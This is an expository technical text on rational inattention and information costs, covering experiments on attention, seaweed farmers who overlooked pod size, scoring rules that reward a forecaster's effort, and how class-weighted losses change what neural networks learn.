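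Bloedel and colleagues describe another cost, nested Shannon entropy, in which the learner first finds out which group of similar states it is facing and then which member of the group. Under some conditions, the learner's answers then change gradually along a scale, following the S-shaped curve found in laboratory experiments. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) adds a cost for finding out what the options are. The learner then sometimes picks even an option that is worse in every state, so it takes actions that a mutual-information learner would never take.

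### Tests on people

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) gave versions of the dots task to students at Columbia and New York University. Each student saw the same problem 50 to 75 times, with the dots in new positions each time. There was no time limit and no charge for looking, so anyone could have counted the dots and been right every time. A few students did, but the others made errors because they preferred to save time and effort.

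Their first experiment, with 28 people, tested whether people's attention depends on the options they are offered. The screen showed 49 or 51 red dots. A safe option paid 50 points, and a second option paid slightly more if 51 dots were red and less if 49 were. (Each point was a one-percentage-point chance of a \$20 prize.) Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points for 49 red dots and nothing for 51. The share choosing the second option when 51 dots were red rose from 28% to 56%. If people's information were fixed, the new option could only have taken choices away from the old ones. But the new option gave people a reason to look carefully, as in the earlier example by Matějka and McKay.

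In the second experiment, 52 people again had to tell 49 from 51, for rewards of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a \$40 prize. Their accuracy rose with the reward, which rules out a fixed capacity, but it rose slowly. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the cost parameters that Dean and Neligh estimated from these data. Generalised entropy is a posterior-separable cost with one extra parameter, which here makes the cost rise much more steeply as beliefs approach certainty.

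| Reward in points | Observed accuracy | Mutual information | Generalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 69% |
| 40 | 71% | 80% | 74% |
| 70 | about 73% | 92% | 75% |
| 95 | 75% | 96% | 76% |

Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals. Of 221 comparisons between two rewards for the same person, 66 showed significantly less improvement than a mutual information cost predicts, and only 8 showed significantly more. Individual data are useful here because a group of people with different costs can respond more slowly to rewards, on average, than any of them would alone.

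The broader theory did better, since the data from 81% of the students were consistent with rational inattention under some form of information cost. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that this is a weak test, because a person passes in this task if they use their information sensibly and do not become less accurate as the reward rises.

The third experiment varied the prior. The screen showed 47 or 53 red dots, a correct answer was worth \$10, and the probability of 47 was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. If costs are posterior-separable with a fixed $T$, people should keep the same posteriors until the prior moves past them, and then stop looking. The results from 54 people partly supported this prediction. Among those who should have stopped looking, 27% to 35% always named the more likely number, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. For people who should have kept looking, posteriors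 changed significantly in only one of six comparisons, even at the lenient 10% level.

The last experiment gave the clearest evidence against mutual information as the form of the cost. The number of red dots on a screen had between 8 and 20 possible values, centred on about 50, and 23 people had to say whether it was in the lower or upper half of the range. If the cost were mutual information, accuracy would be the same for every number. Instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each extra dot away from the middle.

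Dean and Neligh fitted several costs to the second and last experiments together and compared them with a score that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). Mutual information scored 1,681. Adding neighbourhoods improved this only to 1,675, because neighbourhoods do not correct the slow response to rewards, but combining neighbourhoods with generalised entropy lowered the score to 624. When the two experiments were fitted separately, the estimated curvature parameter was 13.4 in the second and 1.05 in the last, where 1 corresponds to ordinary entropy. The reward never changed in the last experiment, so its data contain little information about the response to rewards. A cost estimated from one task may therefore predict behaviour badly in another. The published article, Dean and Neligh (2023), reaches the same two conclusions about mutual information.

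### Features that a learner never notices

In the models described so far, the learner knows which distinctions are worth their cost. Joshua Schwartzstein removed that assumption in a 2014 model of selective attention. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) applies the model to farmers whose harvest depends on many inputs, such as plant spacing and seedling size. A farmer assigns a prior probability $\pi_j$ to each input $j$ affecting the harvest, and tracking that input has a cost $e$ each season. An untracked input varies at random, and at harvest the farmer cannot recall which plants received which amount.

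Suppose tracking seedling size costs a farmer 1. The farmer thinks there is a 2% chance that size matters, and that getting it right would then be worth 20. The expected benefit is 0.4, less than the cost, so the farmer ignores size. The farmer makes the same decision even if the true benefit is 1,000. Without records of seedling size, the farmer cannot use later harvests to correct the belief. Hanna and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit, however small the cost of attention. In standard rational inattention, the learner knows what is worth learning, so the cost of attention limits the loss.

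"Learning Through Noticing" tested its model on seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had 18 years of experience on average. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. In a survey of 489 farmers, 86% could not say how large their pods were and 87% would not guess the best size. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines and the best distance between pods. Pod sizes also varied much more among farmers than these distances did.

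Hanna and colleagues then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 farmers, fieldworkers sorted the pods the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each group on separate lines. Although these trials used only sizes the farmer already planted, the median farmer could expect about 7% more income by moving from their average size to the best of the three, and 23% more by moving from the worst to the best. For the other 52 farmers, fieldworkers planted a set range of weights, and the median predicted gain was 38%. Hanna and colleagues calculated these gains from the trial harvests and past prices, and did not measure the farmers' later income. Farmers did notice the distance between pods, and most already used the better of the two distances tested.

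The farmers were present for the planting and saw or helped with the weighing and the harvest. But when fieldworkers returned after the next planting, those farmers' pod sizes had not changed significantly compared with a control group's. The trial had shown them pods of different sizes, which their own careless cutting already produced every season, and they had never connected size to yield. A pod's starting size is also hard to reconstruct at harvest, although a farmer can still see the distance between pods.

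The fieldworkers then gave each farmer a table of the returns from each pod size on their own plot, and talked through which size had done best. Two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique was 16 percentage points higher in this group than in the control group, and their pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's, on a baseline of 106 grams. The increase in weight is weak evidence on its own, because it was significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level once Hanna and colleagues adjusted for fixed differences between farmers. The change between the two visits is stronger evidence (p = 0.003, or 0.015 with the adjustment). The farmers also knew that a summary was coming, so they had less reason to work out the results for themselves.

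The farmers' mistaken belief about what mattered explains why the loss was so large, and a critic could object that attention costs played no part. It is hard to believe that tracking pod size costs as much as a tenth or a third of a farmer's income. The differences were also large enough to notice. In the sorting trials, a typical farmer's pods spanned 39 grams, and laboratory studies find that people can detect a 2% difference in weight.

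But a mistaken belief alone does not explain why the error lasted for 18 years. In the model, a farmer who could track everything at no cost would learn from the first harvest that pod size matters, unless they had ruled it out completely. Because tracking has a cost, farmers who think pod size is unimportant do not track it, and so they do not find out that they are wrong. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the belief from that of the cost, because the table gave farmers the finished calculation and also showed them that size mattered. A group told only that pod size mattered would have helped, but many of them might not have acted on it, since only about 10% of farmers said they would change their methods on the advice of a government or charity.

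Mistaken beliefs of this kind can come from experience. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the farmers may have learned from other crops that spacing affects the harvest and seed size usually does not. They also cite farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors. These farmers put blankets over the tractors in cold weather, as they would have for a bullock, and neglected to clean the air filters.

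Anyone who infers an information cost from behaviour can confuse it with a mistaken belief, whether the learner is a farmer or a neural network that neglects a predictive feature. An economist who assumed that the seaweed farmers knew the value of pod size would conclude that tracking it cost more than the income they lost by ignoring it. The economist might then recommend higher seaweed prices or cheaper scales, and not think of showing the farmers their own results.

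## How a loss function rewards learning

A learner trades off the cost of information against the gain from better information. For a network, the loss function sets that gain. Two proper losses can reward the same discovery very differently, even though both make honest reports optimal.

Let $B(q)$ be the Bayes risk of a loss at belief $q$. A learner that knows only the prior $\pi$ has an expected loss of $B(\pi)$. If a signal spreads its beliefs into posteriors $Q$, its expected loss becomes the average of $B(Q)$. The reward for learning is the difference:

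$$V = B(\pi) - E[B(Q)].$$

Bayes risk is concave, so $V$ is never negative. $V$ equals the mutual information between the signal and the state under the logarithmic loss, and the variance of the posteriors under the Brier score.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's thesis, derives the same quantity from a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The expected loss from reporting the prior equals the expected loss from reporting the posterior plus $V$, the average divergence of the posterior from the prior. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared difference between the two beliefs, and for the logarithmic loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A result that raises entropy therefore still adds to the reward. For example, one that moves a patient's probability of illness from 1% to 10% has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.144 nats.

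### The same signal under two losses

In one clinic, half the patients have pneumonia, and a signal moves each patient's probability of having it to 20% or 80%, equally often. In another clinic, 1% of patients have pneumonia, and the signal lowers the probability to 0% for 90% of patients and raises it to 10% for the rest.

| Prior | Loss | Bayes risk before | Average after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
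| 0.5 | Brier | 0.2500 | 0.1600 | 36% |
| 0.5 | Logarithmic | 0.6931 | 0.5004 | 28% |
| 0.01 | Brier | 0.0099 | 0.0090 | 9% |
| 0.01 | Logarithmic | 0.0560 | 0.0325 | 42% |

A learner that is certain has a Bayes risk of zero, so the reward for perfect information equals the risk before the signal. Each percentage is the reward for the signal as a share of the reward for perfect information. The Brier score gives the signal a larger share in the clinic where pneumonia is common, and the logarithmic loss gives it a larger share where pneumonia is rare.

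The curvature of the Bayes risk explains the reversal. For the Brier score, the size of the curvature is 2 at every belief. For the logarithmic loss it is $1/(q(1-q))$, which is 4 at a belief of 50%, 11 at 10% and 101 at 1%. The reward for any signal is a weighted sum, with the curvature as the weights:

$$V = \int_0^1 |B''(t)|\,v(t)\,dt.$$

Here $v(t)$ is the value of the signal to a doctor who treats patients whose estimated risk is above a threshold $t$, when a false alarm has a loss of $t$ and a miss $1-t$. A proper loss therefore acts like a weighted mixture of treatment decisions, where the weight on the decision with threshold $t$ is the loss's curvature at $t$.

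As in the earlier examples, a signal is worth nothing to a doctor whose threshold lies outside the range of its posteriors. In the first clinic, the signal is worthless at thresholds below 20% and above 80%. These thresholds account for 16% of the Brier score's reward for perfect information and 32% of the logarithmic loss's reward, because the logarithmic curve bends most sharply near 0 and 1. In the second clinic, the signal is worthless at thresholds above 10%, which account for 82% of the reward under the Brier score and 41% under the logarithmic loss.

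The reward for one piece of information also depends on what the learner already knows. A second X-ray reading usually adds less than the first, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example where the second piece of information adds more. Suppose two fair coins have been flipped, and the learner must predict whether they landed differently. Seeing one coin leaves the probability that they differ at 50%, so it earns no reward under any loss. Seeing the second coin then gives the answer. The choice of loss can create the same pattern, as it did for the doctor whose misses were 4 times as bad as false alarms.

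### Designing a payment that makes a forecaster work

Economists and computer scientists have studied the reverse problem, in which an employer chooses a scoring rule to make a forecaster gather information. A scoring rule is a loss with its sign reversed, paid out as money. Some proper scoring rules give the forecaster a stronger incentive to gather information than others. Doubling every payment always strengthens the incentive, so researchers have to limit the payments, and the best rule depends on which limit they choose.

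*Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1989 model by Kent Osband in which a forecaster can buy precision, the inverse of the variance of the forecast's error, at a constant price per unit. The employer minimises the expected squared error plus the expected payment. The optimal payment has one term that is quadratic in the forecast's error and another that is linear in the error of the initial belief. A forecaster who is penalised $k$ per unit of squared error and pays $c$ per unit of precision buys $\sqrt{k/c}$ units, so quadrupling the penalty doubles the precision.

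Wu gets a different rule by changing the limit on payments, which must now lie between zero and a fixed budget. The employer has no use for money left over, and the forecaster again chooses how precisely to measure an unknown quantity. Wu proves that, for normally distributed errors and several other common types, no payment rule serves the employer better than a fixed prize for any forecast within a set distance of the truth and nothing otherwise, whatever the cost of precision.

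#### One signal, to buy or not

Often the forecaster only has to choose whether to pay for a single signal. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes how Yingkai Li, Jason Hartline and co-authors solved this problem for payments between 0 and 1. The employer knows what the signal can reveal and wants the forecaster to buy it even at a high price. The optimal rule is V-shaped, meaning that a plot of the expected payment against the forecaster's belief has two straight sides that meet at the prior.

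In the clinic where 1% of patients are ill, a V-shaped rule could give a score of 1 for correctly predicting illness and about 0.01 for correctly predicting health. A forecaster without the signal expects a score of 0.01 from either prediction. With the signal, the expected score is 0.0191, a gain of 0.0091. A score of 1 minus the Brier score also stays between 0 and 1, but the signal raises it by only 0.0009. When half the patients are ill, the V-shaped rule gives 1 for any correct diagnosis, and the gain is 0.30, compared with 0.09 under the Brier-based score.

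The V-shaped rule puts all its curvature at the prior. A signal is most valuable to someone who would be undecided without it, so curvature there rewards learning the most. But once the forecaster knows which side of the prior the probability is on, the rule gives no reward for learning more. If the prior is 1%, for example, it gives no extra reward for telling a 10% risk from a 90% risk. A forecaster who believes 10% would also expect the same score from reporting 90%, so the rule is proper only in the weak sense that an honest report never scores worse in expectation than a dishonest one.

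Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, require only that an honest forecaster's expected payment stay between 0 and 1 at every belief. The optimal rule for a known signal is still V-shaped, but individual payments can be much larger. When the prior is 1%, a forecaster who reports a lower probability receives 1 if the patient is healthy and pays 99 if the patient is ill. This rule raises the gain from the signal to 0.91, about a hundred times as large as before, but it works only if the forecaster can pay the 99.

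#### When the employer does not know the signal

Chen and Yu then suppose that the employer knows only which signals are possible and wants the best guarantee across all of them. If the set of possible signals is finite, linear programming can find the optimal rule, and the expected payment under that rule is piecewise linear. The two familiar rules become optimal when the forecaster keeps refining a belief in small steps. A small step with variance $s^2$ around a belief $q$ earns the forecaster about $\tfrac{1}{2}|B''(q)|s^2$, so the incentive depends on the curvature of $B$ at $q$.

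If the employer knows only a minimum size for each step, the incentive is weakest where the curvature is lowest. When both rules are scaled so that the expected payment runs from 0 to 1, the quadratic rule's curvature is 8 everywhere, while the logarithmic rule's falls to 5.8 at a belief of 50%. Chen and Yu prove that every other smooth rule within the limit has a lower minimum curvature than the quadratic rule.

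The answer changes if each step comes from one more yes-or-no observation, such as another flip of a biased coin. Near 0 or 1, another flip barely moves the belief. The variance of the step is proportional to $q(1-q)$, and the curvature of the logarithmic rule is proportional to $1/(q(1-q))$. These factors cancel, so the reward for the next flip is the same at every belief. Chen and Yu show that the logarithmic rule is optimal in this case. Neither rule is best in general, because the best curvature depends on where information moves beliefs the most.

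#### Paying for precision

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) lets the forecaster buy flips of a coin whose probability of heads, $p$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each flip costs $c$, and the forecaster can stop at any time. The forecaster is then paid according to how the coin lands the next day. The paper scales the rules so that the average payment is 0 for a forecaster who never flips and 1 for one who knows $p$ exactly.

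After $n$ flips, another one raises the expected payment by roughly $p(1-p)R''(p)/(2n^2)$, where $R''$ is the curvature of the expected payment. The forecaster stops when this falls below $c$, which happens after about

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,R''(p)}{2c}}$$

flips. If a flip costs one millionth of the perfect forecaster's average payment, the logarithmic rule leads to about 1,610 flips whatever the coin. The quadratic rule leads to about 1,730 flips for a fair coin, but only about 345 for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. This is the same reversal as in the two clinics, now in the amount of work done.

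Neyman and colleagues combine these effects into an index that is proportional to the average error when flips are cheap:

$$\int_0^1 \left(\frac{p(1-p)}{R''(p)}\right)^{1/4} dp.$$

The lowest possible value is 0.253. The logarithmic rule gives 0.260, the quadratic rule 0.279 and the spherical rule, another standard choice, 0.296. The differences are modest, and the ranking depends on which errors matter. For example, the quadratic rule does slightly better than the logarithmic rule if the employer cares about the eighth power of the error, which gives large errors far more weight. In every case, flips must become 16 times cheaper to halve the error. The formula is exact only as the cost approaches zero, but simulations at higher costs gave qualitatively the same results.

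#### Several tasks and risk-averse forecasters

In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) consider a student with several yes-or-no questions to study. Studying question $i$ has a cost $c_i$ and reveals the answer with probability $p_i$; otherwise the student learns nothing. The instructor cannot see the student's effort, and the total mark must stay between 0 and 1.

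To motivate study for a single question, the instructor must offer a maximum mark of at least $2c_i/p_i$, which the student gets for a correct answer, and half that mark for admitting ignorance. If studying costs 0.05 and works half the time, each question needs a maximum mark of 0.2, so an instructor who marks the questions separately can motivate work on only five. An instructor who could see the effort could require work on 20.

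Combining the marks can close part of this gap. When each question is marked separately, the instructor has to reserve enough marks for a student who gets everything right, which rarely happens when there are many questions. The instructor can instead raise the mark for each question and cap the total. If the total is too unpredictable for this to work, the instructor can give full marks above some threshold and nothing below it. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of these two schemes always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result.

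In all these models except Wu's, which allows any attitude to risk, the forecaster cares only about the average payment. Liu and Saona give an example where this assumption matters. An analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success is paid by a quadratic rule with a maximum payment of 100. An honest report pays 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers. Liu and Saona redesign the rule for an analyst whose aversion to risk is known, and the optimal rule for two outcomes still has its corner at the prior. A rule that keeps analysts honest whatever their aversion to risk can elicit little more than which outcome they think is more likely.

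### From forecasters to networks

If a network learns to separate the patients in the second clinic into those with no risk and those with a 10% risk, its average loss falls by 0.0235 under cross-entropy and 0.0009 under the Brier score, just as a forecaster's would. (This concerns the information in the network's outputs, not the features in its hidden layers.) Curvature also enters the training process itself. If the network gives a probability $p$ and the outcome is $y$, the slope of any smooth proper loss with respect to $p$ is

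$$(p-y)\,|B''(p)|.$$

The last step of a binary classifier usually converts a number of any size into a probability $p$, which multiplies the slope of the loss by $p(1-p)$. The slope with respect to that number is then $p-y$ for cross-entropy and $2p(1-p)(p-y)$ for the Brier score. If the network gave an ill patient a 50% probability of being ill, cross-entropy pushes the output towards the right answer twice as strongly as the Brier score does. If the network gave 1%, cross-entropy pushes about 50 times as strongly.

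The overall scale of the loss matters much less for a network than the size of a payment does for a person. A forecaster who is paid too little can skip the work and just report the prior. A network has no such option, and its parameters keep adjusting for as long as engineers run the training. In ordinary gradient descent, each step is the slope multiplied by a number called the learning rate. If engineers double the loss and halve the learning rate, every step stays the same, so the network learns the same things. Adam, a widely used training method, divides each step by the typical size of recent slopes, which automatically cancels most of a change in scale. Scale does matter if the training objective has another term, such as a penalty on large parameters, because doubling only the prediction loss changes the balance between the two terms.

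This complicates applying rational inattention to networks. In that model, doubling the payoffs at a fixed price of information makes the learner acquire more of it. But if a network's loss is doubled and its learning rate is halved, it learns exactly what it did before, so an economist using the model would have to conclude that the price had doubled too. A pseudo-cost estimated from a network is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the loss and the training settings. Differences in how the loss curves at different beliefs are harder to cancel by changing the learning rate. If the learning rate is set so that the Brier score matches cross-entropy at 50%, the Brier score's gradient is still about 25 times weaker at 1%.

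The optimal payment schemes mostly do not carry over to network training. Their corners and cut-offs make the most of a limited budget, and network training has no such budget. A person can also work towards a fixed prize that is still out of reach, but gradient descent needs a nonzero slope. Under a V-shaped rule or a fixed prize, the slope is almost always zero, because a small change in the network's output almost never changes the payment. Risk aversion is not a concern, since ordinary training minimises the average loss.

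A network also may not learn a distinction even when the reward for it is large. The curvature determines how much the loss would fall if the network made the distinction, but not how hard the distinction is to find. In the two-coin problem, a person who knew that the observations are useless separately would buy both. Gradient descent does not plan ahead in this way. It can still learn the two-coin rule because it adjusts many parameters at once, but the loss starts to fall only when the network begins to combine the two inputs.

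## Why weighting errors can weaken learning

Weighted training rests on what Autor and colleagues call the aligned learning premise, which is that a network trained on its users' priorities will serve them better because those priorities can guide what it learns. The earlier example of a learner estimating three quantities seems to support this premise, since the learner rightly used its first bit on the quantity whose errors mattered most.

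In the three-quantity example, each weight belonged to a separate question, but in the pneumonia case the class weights belong to the two possible answers to one question. Raising one weight makes it safer to give that answer without looking at the X-ray. If only errors on ill patients counted, a network could report a 100% probability of pneumonia for everyone and have a loss of zero, so using the X-rays would gain it nothing.

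Autor and colleagues argue that large but finite weights have a milder version of the same effect:

1. The loss shapes what a network learns as well as what it reports, because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss.
2. The network learns imperfectly, so the strength of its incentives matters. If it could learn everything, the weights would affect only its reports.
3. The weights push up the best report for the favoured class.
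4. A report that is already close to 100% barely moves when the network's belief changes.
5. Better beliefs therefore lower the loss by less, and the network learns less.

A short calculation shows that reports become inflated and unresponsive. It is harder to show that networks learn less as a result, because whether they do depends on the scale of the weights and on how learning responds to rewards.

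### The best report under a weighted loss

Let $u(a,y)$ be the value, never negative, of giving answer $a$ when the truth is $y$. Autor and colleagues start from any strictly proper loss $\ell$ and weight it by these values, so that a report $p$ has a loss of $\sum_a u(a,y)\,\ell(p,a)$ when the truth is $y$. At a belief $q$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_y q_y \sum_a u(a,y)\,\ell(p,a) = \sum_a \bar u(a)\,\ell(p,a), \qquad \bar u(a) = \sum_y q_y\,u(a,y).$$

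Here $\bar u(a)$ is the expected value of answer $a$. Dividing every $\bar u(a)$ by their total makes them add up to one, like probabilities, and does not change which report is best. The right-hand side is then the ordinary expected loss of a forecaster who holds those probabilities. Since the loss is strictly proper, the best report is

$$p_a = \frac{\bar u(a)}{\sum_b \bar u(b)}.$$

For example, suppose a network gives a patient a 10% chance of having bacterial pneumonia, a 20% chance of having viral pneumonia and a 70% chance of being healthy. Naming the right type of pneumonia is worth 10, naming the wrong type is worth 6, and correctly calling a patient healthy is worth 1. The expected values of the three answers are 2.2, 2.6 and 0.7, so the best reports are proportional to these, at 40%, 47% and 13%. The answer with the highest report always has the highest expected value, so the engineer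 can pick it.

With class weights, only correct answers have value. If pneumonia has a weight of $w_1$ and health has a weight of $w_0$, the formula becomes

$$p = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)},$$

which is the inflated report from the first section, now for any weights. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derived this two-class version earlier and showed how to reverse it:

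$$q = \frac{w_0\,p}{w_1(1-p) + w_0\,p}.$$

When errors are weighted 99 to 1, a report of 95% converts back to a belief of 16%. Because you can recover the belief from the weighted report, the two contain the same information.

### How weights change the reward

Let $B_w(q)$ be the Bayes risk of weighted cross-entropy, whose curvature sets the reward for learning. Because the report is already the best one, a tiny change in it has no effect on the expected loss. The slope of the Bayes risk is therefore just the difference between the two penalties:

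$$B_w'(q) = -w_1\ln p + w_0\ln(1-p).$$

The best report changes with the belief at the rate $w_0w_1/(w_0+q(w_1-w_0))^2$. Differentiating once more and substituting this rate gives the formula in Gans:

$$B_w''(q) = -\frac{w_0w_1}{q(1-q)\,(w_0+q(w_1-w_0))}.$$

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, a belief of 50% produces a report of 99%, and raising the belief to 60% raises the report only to 99.3%. At a belief of 50%, the curvature is 4% of its value under equal weights of 0.5. It is 18% of the equal-weight value at a belief of 10% and matches it at 1%. Only below 1% does the weighted curve bend more sharply than the equal-weight curve, by a factor that approaches 1.98 as the belief approaches zero.

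The table shows what this does to the reward for particular discoveries.

| Belief before | Beliefs after | Unweighted reward | Weighted reward | Weighted as a share of unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% or 80% | 0.0964 | 0.0041 | 4% |
| 10% | 2% or 50% | 0.0639 | 0.0106 | 17% |
| 1% | 0% or 10% | 0.0117 | 0.0106 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0% or 0.5% | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | 178% |

These figures do not yet show that the weights are a mistake. A doctor with a 99-to-1 ratio treats anyone whose risk is above 1%, so telling 20% from 80%, or 2% from 50%, doesn't change the doctor's decision. The weights remove most of the reward for distinctions the doctor wouldn't use. They keep most of the reward for the one useful discovery in the table, separating patients with no risk from those with a 10% risk. Someone who accepts the aligned learning premise would want roughly this.

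The lost rewards matter if a second doctor uses a threshold of 30%, because that doctor would want to know which patients are at 20% and which at 80%. They can also matter during training, since a network may need to make coarse distinctions before it can make finer ones. If it starts by estimating a risk of about 50% for everyone and gets little reward for changing that estimate, it may be slow to find the patients whose risk is below 1%.

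### Rare diseases and the scale of the weights

In a clinic where 1% of patients are ill, a network that has learned anything useful will estimate a risk below 1% for most patients. The weighted curve bends more sharply at these low probabilities, and its flattening at 50% affects few patients. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal reward is higher at extreme probabilities, and suggest that weighted training might therefore give the best incentives where early learning is very easy.

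Some evidence points the other way. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses networks in which engineers retrain only the last layer, and measures the error rate on whichever class does worse. Weighting helps when the two classes overlap a good deal, but the unweighted model does better when they are far apart and the problem is easy. The best weight shrinks as the separation grows. The result does not directly refute the suggestion, because this measure differs from the weighted loss and the hidden features stay fixed, but it gives no reason to expect weights to help most on easy problems.

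The comparison also depends on the overall scale of the weights. The 99-to-1 ratio fixes the best report, but engineers can multiply both weights by any number without changing that ratio. The next table gives the curvature relative to ordinary cross-entropy, in which both weights are 1. The previous section's comparison of weights 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to the row with 1.98 and 0.02.

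| Weight on pneumonia | Weight on health | At a belief of 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 90 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 0.505 | 46 | 25 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 1.21 | 0.012 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Multiplying the penalty on ill patients by 99, with no other change, gives the first row, where the reward for learning is higher at every belief short of certainty. The second row keeps the total weight on the clinic's patients the same as without weighting. The fourth row applies to this clinic the rule that Autor and colleagues used in their experiments. They scaled the weights so that a network that outputs only the class frequencies would have the same expected loss with and without weighting.

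Because the rows are multiples of one another, the figure at 1% is about 25 times the figure at 50% at any scale, and the weights always shift reward from high beliefs to low ones relative to ordinary cross-entropy. But whether the reward at a given belief rises or falls depends on the scale.

Autor and colleagues argue that engineers cannot restore the incentive to learn by using larger weights, because they would normally offset the change with a lower learning rate. This is correct for ordinary gradient descent, but it also weakens the claim that weights reduce the incentive. If the learning rate can cancel the scale of the weights, only the shape of the curve matters, and the shape shows that the weights redirect learning, not that the network learns less overall.

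### Gans's separation theorem

Autor and colleagues consider a single objective. Gans asks when unweighted training is at least as good for every possible user. He models training as the choice of a posterior distribution. Let $B$ be the Bayes risk of the training loss. Among all the posterior distributions that average to the prior, the trained network ends up with the one that minimises

$$E[B(Q)] + C(Q).$$

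The information cost $C(Q)$ represents anything that makes informative predictions harder to obtain, such as limited data, a small network, a penalty on large parameters or stopping training early. Gans uses this problem to describe how a change in the loss affects what a network learns, but he does not claim that gradient descent solves it.

The main condition is a diminishing value of information. It requires weighting to reduce the reward for a more informative posterior distribution by more than it reduces the reward for a less informative one. With two outcomes, this means that the difference

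$$\Delta(q) = B_w(q) - B_0(q)$$

between the weighted and unweighted Bayes risks is strictly convex. In other words, the weighted curve bends less.

Gans's contraction theorem then states that unweighted training produces the more spread-out beliefs. Let $Q_0$ be the beliefs from unweighted training and $Q_w$ those from weighted training. Each is optimal for its own loss, so

$$E[B_w(Q_w)] + C(Q_w) \le E[B_w(Q_0)] + C(Q_0),$$
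$$E[B_0(Q_0)] + C(Q_0) \le E[B_0(Q_w)] + C(Q_w).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

$$E[\Delta(Q_w)] \le E[\Delta(Q_0)].$$

If $Q_w$ were more spread out than $Q_0$, the convexity of $\Delta$ would make the left side larger, which contradicts the inequality. So if one set of beliefs is more spread out than the other, it must be $Q_0$.

The separation theorem follows because, as the first section explained, more spread-out beliefs with the same average are at least as good for every decision maker. Under Gans's assumptions, engineers should therefore train without weights and let each user apply their own threshold. This holds whatever users want, even if their priorities change after training.

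### A worked example

Gans illustrates the theorem with a family of losses whose Bayes risks are

$$B_t(q) = q - (1-t)q^2,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ this is the Bayes risk of the Brier score. At $t=1$ it is a straight line and learning has no reward. The cost is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\mathrm{Var}(Q)^2$. For these losses the reward for learning is $(1-t)$ times the variance $v$ of the beliefs, so the network chooses $v$ to maximise

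$$(1-t)\,v - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}v^2.$$

The solution is $v = (1-t)/\lambda$, unless that exceeds the variance of perfect information.

Suppose 30% of patients are ill and $\lambda = 10$. The variance is then 0.10 at $t=0$, 0.05 at $t=0.5$ and zero at $t=1$. Gans picks a posterior distribution in which the network assigns one group of patients zero probability of illness and everyone else the same positive probability. The last two columns of the table show the average loss for a doctor who makes the best use of these probabilities, when a false alarm has a loss of 1.

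| $t$ | Share of patients not ruled out | Their probability of illness | Loss if a miss costs 1 | Loss if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 63% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 47% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

At $t=0.5$ the network has still learned something, but it doesn't help a doctor who considers both errors equally bad. Nobody's risk is above 50%, so this doctor treats no one, just as they would without the network. The cautious doctor treats everyone the network hasn't ruled out, and gives twice as many unnecessary treatments at $t=0.5$ as at $t=0$.

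The example is simpler than class weighting, because raising $t$ flattens the curve by the same amount at every belief, whereas a 99-to-1 ratio changes its shape. Unweighted training is better for every doctor here only because Gans selects matching posterior distributions. The reward and the cost depend only on the variance, so any distribution with the right variance is equally good for the network. At $t=0$, for instance, the network could instead confirm pneumonia with certainty in 17% of patients and give the rest a probability of 16%. The cautious doctor would then have to treat everyone, with a loss of 0.70, and would do better with the network trained at $t=0.5$.

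### Can the two sets of beliefs be compared?

That exception is possible because neither set of beliefs is more spread out than the other. Gans rules out such cases by assuming that the beliefs from weighted and unweighted training can always be ranked this way, which he calls a substantive restriction. The assumption holds automatically if training differs in only one respect that makes predictions more or less informative, such as the amount of data or the size of the network. Without it, his proof shows only that weighted training cannot produce strictly more informative beliefs.

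The assumption excludes the situation in which weights are most likely to help. In the first section's clinic, where half the patients are ill, one test rules out pneumonia for a quarter of all patients and the other confirms it for a quarter. Suppose a learner can run only one test, and ruling out costs 0.02 while confirming costs 0.01. Cross-entropy gives both tests the same reward, so a learner trained without weights chooses the confirming test because it costs less. With weights of 1 on pneumonia and 0.25 on health, the reward is 0.117 for ruling out and 0.074 for confirming, so the learner chooses to rule out. This is the better test for a doctor who considers a miss 4 times as bad as a false alarm, so weighted training serves that doctor better even though the example satisfies the diminishing-value condition.

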